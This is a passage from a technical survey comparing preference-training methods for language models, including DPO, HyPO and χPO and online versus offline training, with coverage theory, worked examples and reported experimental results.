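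The bounds are too loose to predict how large the difference is. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, at least one ten-token text has a probability of $10^{-47}$ or less under the reference policy, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{47}$. For $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, local coverage includes policies up to 20 nats from the reference policy. One of them writes that text 19% of the time, so $C_{\text{loc}}$ is at least $10^{46}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that $C_{\text{loc}}$ can be exponentially large but assume it is not. The policy that RLHF aims for is less extreme, because its weights stay below the limit of about 500 million given earlier.

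Global coverage is also not always enough for DPO, because the theorem assumes a small error on the data, which a misspecified policy may not be able to reach. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO's result then depends on how often each pair occurs in the data, even with exact optimization.

For example, suppose a policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and its implicit rewards for A, B and C can only be 0, $\theta$ and $2\theta$, perhaps because C has twice as many headings as B. With unlimited pairs from the data policy, including the 1% of responses that are type C, the best fit is $\theta \approx 0.16$, which gives C the highest implicit reward. At $\beta = 0.05$, the policy writes C 39% of the time and the true reward falls from 0.476 to 0.437, so DPO has overoptimized without sampling any responses.

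### Adding a penalty on the policy's own samples

The theory suggests a remedy that needs no new labels. Song and colleagues' *hybrid preference optimization* (HyPO) minimizes

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term uses the labeled pairs. The second, the KL penalty, uses responses sampled from the current policy and requires only the probabilities that the current and reference policies assign to them. Among the policies that fit the A and B pairs exactly, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy writes C about 1.5% of the time. The penalty therefore determines how often the policy writes C, which the pairs leave unspecified, by keeping the policy close to the reference.

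Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR summaries and ran each method three times.

| Model | Method | Win rate (GPT-4 as judge) | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The improvement is well beyond the variation between runs for the larger model, but less certain for the smaller one, where the standard deviations were about 2.5 points. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference policy over five passes through the data.

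HyPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests general instructions, from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO raised it to 28.4%. This version of HyPO also penalized long responses, so the gain may not come from the KL penalty alone. Sampling increased training time from 3 hours to 18.

HyPO's win rates on summaries were still below those published for PPO. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage may not explain all of RLHF's advantage, and suggest that a separate reward model might generalize better.

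### Pessimism and chi-squared preference optimization

A KL penalty can't rule out enormous importance weights, as an earlier section showed. Research on offline reinforcement learning offers a stricter principle, *pessimism*, which is to judge each policy by the worst reward function that the data still allow. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) writes it as

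$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{C}}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is a confidence set of reward functions. With 100 pairs in the A/B/C example, the standard error of C's score is about 1.4. Subtracting two standard errors lowers the score from 1.0 to −1.8, and C no longer looks attractive.

Searching a confidence set of neural networks isn't practical. Huang and colleagues get a similar effect by adding half the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. With $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the penalty is the average of $\tfrac12(w-1)^2 + w\log w$ under the reference policy. The optimal policy then satisfies

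$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\phi\big(w(x,y)\big) + \text{a constant for the prompt}, \qquad \phi(w) = w + \log w,$$

since $\phi$ is the derivative of the penalty. The constant cancels in a comparison, as it does in DPO. *Chi-squared preference optimization* (χPO) therefore minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\phi\big(w(x,y_w)\big)-\beta\,\phi\big(w(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big],$$

with the difference between the two terms clipped to a fixed range. Apart from the clipping, the only change to DPO is the added $w$. Huang and colleagues keep the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can push probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula for the reward breaks down.

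The change greatly reduces how much a response's probability has to rise to represent a high reward. Suppose a response's reward is 1 point higher than that of a response whose probability hasn't changed. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO has to make the higher-reward response 22,000 times as likely as it was before training to represent that difference, while χPO has to make it only 8.8 times as likely.

The next table applies both penalties to the scores from the A/B/C example, in which C is overrated by 0.8. The data policy's true reward is 0.476.

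| $\beta$ | Share of C, KL only | True reward, KL only | Share of C, KL and chi-squared | True reward, KL and chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.492 | 3% | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 0.369 | 5% | 0.513 |
| 0.05 | 99% | 0.205 | 9% | 0.539 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.200 | 20% | 0.521 |
| 0.005 | 100% | 0.200 | 76% | 0.297 |

The combined penalty reaches a true reward of 0.539, while the KL penalty alone can reach at most about 0.496, so increasing $\beta$ alone can't match it. The combined penalty still fails when $\beta$ is very small.

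#### Why the guarantee needs less coverage

A simplified version of Huang and colleagues' argument shows why the chi-squared term works. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the reward error on the data policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the gain in score overstates the true gain by at most $s\sqrt{\chi^2}$, while the chi-squared part of the penalty costs $\tfrac12\beta\chi^2$. For any policy at all,

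$$s\sqrt{\chi^2}-\tfrac12\beta\chi^2 \;\le\; \frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

The optimal policy's gain in score must be at least as large as its penalty, since otherwise the reference policy would be better. Its true reward can therefore be at most $s^2/(2\beta)$ below the reference policy's. In the example, $s$ is about 0.08, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the true reward can't fall by more than 0.032, whereas it fell by 0.107 with the KL penalty alone.

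Huang and colleagues' full theorem compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi'$. With $\beta$ tuned to suit $\pi'$, the loss in average true reward is at most on the order of

$$V e^{2R}\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[w]\;\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of labeled pairs, $R$ the range of the true reward, $V$ the range of the implicit reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that training could produce, and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. The term $\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[w]$, where $w = \pi'/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the average importance weight over the comparison policy's own responses, and it equals the square of that policy's coverage coefficient. It depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy alone. The corresponding guarantee for DPO contains the largest such average among all policies that training could produce.

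Their example shows the difference. A reference policy writes a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have probability $1/(2n)$. One is worth 1, and the other, like all remaining responses, is worth 0. With $n$ labeled pairs, there is a good chance that neither rare response appears, so a reward model may mix them up. If it does, then for $n = 100$ and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's policy writes the worthless rare response 60% of the time, compared with 3% for χPO. A larger $\beta$ would protect DPO but also keep the policy from favoring the safe response strongly enough.

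#### Experiments and limits

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1B on TL;DR summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods are indistinguishable at the usual settings, shown in the first row. χPO tolerates weak regularization and long training, which ruin DPO. It can still be overtrained, since its win rate at $\beta = 0.05$ fell by 8 points between the second and fourth passes. A developer who tunes DPO carefully may gain little from switching to χPO.

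The guarantee has practical limits too. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 for a reward range of 5, and the best $\beta$ depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know. The theory also assumes that the reference policy wrote the labeled responses, which isn't true of datasets such as UltraFeedback. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) addresses this mismatch, and *SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to corrupted and privacy-protected labels. Other robust variants of DPO still need broad coverage. For example, *TPO* (2026), which optimizes for the worst mix of user groups and the worst small change to the prompts, assumes that the data cover all such cases.

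Without the Bradley-Terry model, coverage of one good policy is no longer enough for any method. If preferences can go in circles, there may be no best response, so the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Checking this requires data on its possible opponents. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the dataset covers such a policy well but can't be used to tell the problems apart. Any method, however many pairs it uses, fails on at least one of the two problems, where some opponent beats its policy at least 53% of the time on average. An iterative version of χPO has a weaker guarantee that is useful when the data cover a nearly best opponent for every policy.

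### Do implicit rewards generalize as well as explicit ones?

DPO relies on the policy's network to extend the labels to new responses, so it matters how well an implicit reward ranks responses outside its training data. Lin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same preference pairs. The two kinds were about equally accurate on new pairs from the training dataset. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, by 3 percentage points on average and up to 7.

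Lin and colleagues also kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced the responses with ones from a Llama 3 model, taken both before and after its preference training. The explicit reward model was again more accurate. When they used each kind of reward model to label new responses for two further rounds of DPO, the explicit model produced a better policy. Its win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9%, compared with 11.1% for the other policy.

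In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trace the difference to how the two kinds of reward model calculate a reward. An explicit model applies one set of weights to the network's internal representation of the whole response. If two responses have similar meanings and therefore similar representations, raising one's score also raises the other's. An implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of specific tokens. Making one wording more likely can make a different wording of the same answer less likely, because the two compete for probability.

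They prove an extreme version for one-token responses and a network whose internal representations stay fixed. In this setting, an implicit reward model ranks pairs of new tokens no better than chance, however long it trains, because each training step changes only the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens, as with C's logit earlier. An explicit reward model can rank the new tokens correctly if their representations are informative.

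The effect is also strong in full networks. The researchers trained four language models to prefer responses that agree with a statement over ones that disagree, using four fixed wordings of each. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only 2% correctly.

Results on ordinary datasets are less one-sided. The table shows average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

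| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

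Explicit reward models handle new wording better, but after training on UltraFeedback the implicit ones were 10 points more accurate on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave explaining that advantage to future work. A policy in training usually answers familiar kinds of prompts in new words, which is more like the paraphrase tests than a change of subject. But neither team measured how accurately an implicit reward ranks responses from the DPO policy that defines it.

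Even an accurate implicit reward doesn't guarantee a good policy. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked correct routes above incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, yet the model never generated a correct route. Training can rank a correct answer first by making it a thousand times as likely, but if its original probability was one in a trillion, the policy will still almost never write it.

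### Two ways to reach the same bad response

On-policy reinforcement learning exploits the reward model's mistakes by reinforcing the policy's responses that the reward model overrates. DPO avoids this because it never scores new responses, but it risks changing the probability of unlabeled responses as a side effect of fitting the labeled ones.

| | On-policy training with a fixed reward model | DPO |
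|---|---|---|
| Which unlabeled responses gain probability | Those with high scores, including overrated ones | Those that the network happens to favor while fitting old pairs |
| What limits the shift | Bounded scores and a KL penalty on new samples | No direct limit outside the dataset |
| What a developer sees | The score rises whether or not quality does | The loss falls whether or not new responses are good |
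| What more labels of the old kind fix | Errors due to scarce labels, but not misspecification | The same |

The search makes reinforcement learning riskier than DPO when the reward model greatly overrates a response that the policy can find. DPO is riskier when the dataset lacks whole kinds of response, because no score or penalty then restrains the policy. A developer can check for this without new labels by sampling from the DPO policy and measuring its KL divergence from the reference policy. In the A/B/C example, two policies fit the pairs with identical loss, but the divergence is 0.4 nats for the one that never writes C and 3.9 nats for the one that writes C 90% of the time.

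## Do on-policy methods beat offline ones in experiments?

On-policy methods beat offline ones in most controlled experiments, even when both start from the same human labels. Responses from a slightly older version of the policy work about as well as new ones generated at every step. The advantage shrinks or disappears when the starting model already tends to produce good responses, or when the reward is as hard to learn as the policy.

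Many of these experiments use *online DPO*, which applies DPO's loss to responses from the current policy. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring become the chosen and rejected responses. Researchers can then compare training on fixed data with training on the policy's own responses without also switching from DPO to PPO.

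### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Five things can distort a comparison: tuning and computing effort, the starting model, the labels, the distance from the reference policy, and the judge.

Tuning can change which method does better. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on programming problems. The starting model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with small batches lowered this to 18.0%, while PPO with normalized advantages, larger batches and a slowly updated KL reference raised it to 44.4%. A version of DPO that trained on the policy's own programs reached 34.2%, which is better than small-batch PPO but worse than the tuned version.

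DPO's results in a safety test depended heavily on the starting model. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with DPO answered safely 55.4% of the time. When Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the starting model on safe responses from the preference data, the rate rose to 71.8%. The same step barely changed PPO's rate, from 99.5% to 99.6%.

In their most dramatic result, PPO solved 22.4% of a harder set of programming problems and DPO solved none. But the two methods had different labels, which complicates the comparison. PPO could run its new programs against test cases, while DPO learned only from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset. New labels alone weren't enough to improve DPO, since a version that trained on its own tested programs solved 3.2%, less than the starting model's 15.2%.

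A method can also lose because it was trained for too long. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models on TL;DR summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method with a different loss. They tried seven penalty strengths. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, as it does with a separate reward model. With weak penalties, the win rate peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. IPO and larger models were less prone to this decline. The win rates fit Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning, $d\,(a' - b'\log d)$ with $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, although a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well.

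On this curve, which method gains more can depend on where each one stops. Suppose method 1 has $a' = 1$, method 2 has $a' = 0.9$, and both have $b' = 0.3$. Method 1 has the higher gain whenever the two are compared at the same KL divergence. But if method 1 runs to a KL divergence of 400, its gain is 2.03, while method 2 gains 2.22 if it stops at its peak, near a KL divergence of 55.

The choice of AI judge can change which method scores higher. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested online DPO and GRPO on Arena-Hard. Online DPO led by 60.1 to 55.0 with an older GPT-4 model as the judge, but GRPO led by 54.3 to 50.4 with GPT-4o.

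### Comparisons that change only the responses

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used IPO's loss for both online and offline training. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labeled four public datasets. The offline policy learned directly from those labels. The online policy learned from its own new responses, labeled by a smaller preference model trained on the same data.

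They compared the policies at equal KL divergence. They tried several settings for offline training but only one for online training, which should have favored the offline policy. Both methods overoptimized, but online training generally did better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak performance on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summaries and helpful dialogue than for harmless dialogue and Chatbot Arena conversations.

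*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with DPO on TL;DR summaries. The reward model and the offline policy learned from the same human preferences and started from the same fine-tuned model. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and worst. Both methods used the same settings and number of training steps. Online DPO did better by 10 to 12 percentage points, even though the researchers had tuned offline DPO until it did much better than in earlier papers.

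Lanchantin and colleagues tested how recent the responses need to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and, every $s$ steps, updated the model that writes the responses to the latest version of the trained model. Training is fully online at $s = 1$ and *semi-online* at larger values. In the offline run, the starting model wrote all the responses. A program checked answers to math problems, and a public reward model scored responses to real users' requests. The last two columns use GPT-4o as the judge.

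| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
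| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

(The paper's table appears to swap two column labels. The figures here follow the labels that match its other results.)

On math, responses from a model up to $s = 100$ steps old worked as well as fresh ones. On users' requests, training at $s = 100$ was unstable, but $s = 5$ gave nearly the same results as online DPO. Semi-online training is easier to run efficiently because it can generate many responses in parallel between updates.

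The offline policy also trained on responses from its own starting model, so its disadvantage comes from using those responses after the policy has changed, not from another model's style. The chat results need some caution because the reward model favored long responses and the policies learned to write them, though AlpacaEval adjusts for length. Online DPO on users' requests also lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, a substantial drop that a comparison on chat alone would not show.

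### Why sampling should not help, in theory

In online training, the policy learns from the labels of a reward model that was itself trained only on the original preferences, so generating new responses adds no information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues prove that online and offline training therefore reach the same policy under ideal conditions.

In the simplest version, the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions, so every reward is the log-probability of some policy. Offline training finds the policy $\hat\pi$ that fits the preferences best, and the best-fitting reward is then $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$. As the previous section noted, every policy is the optimum for the reward it encodes. This remains true when a bonus for entropy (a measure of how varied the responses are) replaces the KL penalty, so reinforcement learning on $\hat r$ produces $\hat\pi$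 again. The result doesn't depend on how many preferences there are or which responses they cover. Since online training does better in practice, at least one of the ideal conditions must fail. Training may not find the best fit, or a reward may be easier to learn from limited data than a policy.

### Which explanation fits the evidence?

#### Coverage of good responses

A policy that changes during training produces a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test whether this range explains the advantage of online training, Tang and colleagues saved every labeled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline, in random order. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. On most tasks, the shuffled pairs gave little improvement over the original dataset, even though they covered the same responses as the online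 run. Shuffling them slightly did no harm, which agrees with the semi-online results.

Coverage still matters in some cases. On Chatbot Arena conversations, the shuffled pairs nearly closed the gap. They also worked about as well as online training with a different loss, Best-of-2, which only trains the policy to imitate the better response in each pair. On two of three tasks, the shuffled pairs came closer to matching online training as the policy got larger.

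Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that newer responses help when a policy is trained to write responses the starting model rarely wrote. Newer responses sped up learning for policies trained to write the shortest possible responses, but made little difference for policies trained to write responses of average length. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) provides theoretical support, finding that on-policy DPO has an exponential advantage over any offline method limited to the starting policy's responses.

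#### Negative examples from the policy itself

Lowering the probability of rejected responses, as DPO and IPO do, has a large effect only if the policy generates them. If a response makes up half of a policy's output, lowering its logit by 1 cuts its share to 27%. If the policy generates it once in 10,000 responses, the same change moves less than 0.01% of the probability. The policy may have already stopped generating the old rejected responses, while its current mistakes go uncorrected.

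This could explain why shuffling hurt IPO but not Best-of-2, which has no negative examples. It also fits another experiment, in which Tang and colleagues trained the starting model offline on pairs of responses written by the final online policy. These responses were much better than the original ones, but the trained policy improved only slightly. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model generally worked better, so closeness to the policy seems to matter more than quality. Tajwar and colleagues also found that negative examples and on-policy sampling each improve results, and that the benefits add up.

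Sampling negative examples from the policy isn't enough, though, because the labels also have to identify which samples are worse than the rest. The average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over a policy's own responses is zero, so lowering the log-probabilities of random samples by equal amounts has no effect on average. Swamy and colleagues use this to prove that one method, which treats the policy's samples as rejected responses, makes the same average update as imitating the chosen responses. If the labels come from a reward model that overrates a response, online DPO will reinforce that response.

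#### A reward that is easier to learn than a policy

Recognizing a good summary is often easier than writing one. Swamy and colleagues call this a *generation-verification gap* and propose it as the main reason for the online advantage. On their account, a reward model can learn a simple rule for judging summaries from relatively few labels. Online training then searches only among policies that do well under such a rule, while offline training searches among all policies.

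Several of their results support this. Separate reward models ranked held-out pairs more accurately than implicit rewards did, and selected better summaries in best-of-n sampling. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one of the same size. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already trained offline on the reward model's preference data, so the reward model had evidently learned something from that data that the policy had not.

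They then tried to eliminate the gap. With two-word summaries, which should be about as easy to write as to judge, online DPO raised the win rate by only about 1 point. In another test, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary. A reward model would have to memorize the references to reproduce that score. Online DPO gave no improvement in this test, although a second pass of offline DPO still helped slightly.

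The two-word test doesn't distinguish this explanation from coverage, because there are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. The ROUGE-L test is more informative because the summaries kept their normal length. But a reward that is hard to learn also produces an inaccurate reward model, which would give poor labels whichever explanation is right. The ROUGE-L result shows that online training needs a reward model that has learned something useful, but not that the reward must be simpler than the policy.

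Tang and colleagues found that policies that rank responses better don't necessarily write better ones. Using each policy's probabilities as an implicit reward, they found that policies trained offline ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. Policies trained online ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better responses. Offline training rewards correct ranking of a fixed set of pairs, whereas online training keeps moving probability toward the better of the policy's current responses. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues likewise found almost no relationship between a policy's ranking accuracy and its win rate. Making an offline policy better at ranking old pairs is therefore unlikely to make it write as well as an online one.

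A separate preference model was more accurate than either kind of policy on the responses from Tang and colleagues' online runs. Its accuracy declined as the policy moved away from the original data, but it evidently remained useful for much of training.

An easier-to-learn reward can't explain every online advantage. In Lanchantin and colleagues' math experiments, online DPO was 5 points more accurate than offline DPO on MATH500, even though a program checked the answers in both cases, so neither had to learn a reward.

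#### More computing or more labels

Longer training doesn't explain online DPO's advantage on summaries. Swamy and colleagues compared two passes of offline DPO with one offline pass followed by one online pass, and the run with the online pass did better. Having more generated pairs doesn't seem to explain the advantage either, because nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely raised the win rate.

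But online DPO uses more compute than offline DPO for the same number of training steps, because it has to generate and score 25 summaries per post and needs a reward model. Tang and colleagues also compared methods at equal KL divergence rather than equal compute. Their results show that sampling improves the policy, but they don't show that it is the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

The summary experiments also rule out extra human labels as the cause of the online advantage, because both methods used the same ones. In the math experiments, however, the program's check of each new answer adds correct information that wasn't in the old data, whereas a reward model's score is only a prediction from old labels. Some of the online advantage on math may therefore come from better information about the policy's current mistakes.

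### When offline training matches or wins

Offline training can do as well as online training when the starting model wrote the data. Swamy and colleagues sampled summaries from their fine-tuned starting model and had GPT-4o label them. Offline DPO on this dataset did about as well as online DPO from the same starting model. Both methods used the same kind of summaries and differed only in the labels, which came from GPT-4o for offline DPO and from the reward model for online DPO. Online training helped again once it started from the offline-trained policy, whose summaries differed from those in the dataset.

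That result covers a single round with a fixed set of samples from the policy. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline run also used the starting model's responses, but it fell behind over many updates. Using data close to the policy therefore seems to make offline training competitive mainly in short runs.

When Swamy and colleagues reduced the number of human preferences in a summarization experiment, both methods got worse, but online DPO kept its lead of 10 to 12 points. For summaries, then, the evidence doesn't support the idea that offline training is the better choice when labels are few, which might seem plausible because a reward model trained on few labels should be easier to exploit.

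Poorly controlled reinforcement learning can perform worse than DPO. In Ackermann and colleagues' baselines, which used a default KL penalty, DPO beat PPO or GRPO in three of six settings.

Offline DPO also outperformed online DPO in *CroCo* (2026), which trains models across languages on their own responses. A public reward model scored 16 responses to each prompt. Offline DPO improved on the baseline by about 0.6 on the paper's scale by step 200 and stayed there. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and varied more. The paper's explanation is that online training repeatedly exploits the biases of an outside reward model, while offline training uses the reward model's scores only once, to build the dataset.

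An outside reward model can't be the cause on its own, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used one for chat and got much better results with online training. The reward model's quality on the particular language and task may matter more. Tuning could matter too, since Lanchantin and colleagues report that DPO often became unstable until they adjusted the optimizer.

In image generation, the answer can also depend on the loss. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that online DPO beat offline DPO, but offline supervised fine-tuning beat the online version. The dataset's preferred images were usually better than those the model could generate quickly during training. Supervised fine-tuning only imitates preferred images, so it benefits from better examples even if they come from another source.

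Offline training can be worthwhile despite a lower score when sampling takes a lot of work. A research agent, for example, may need many searches and tool calls to complete a task. *OffSeeker* (2026) therefore generates several attempts at each task with the fine-tuned starting model, selects about 21,000 pairs and trains on them with DPO, without running the agent again during training.
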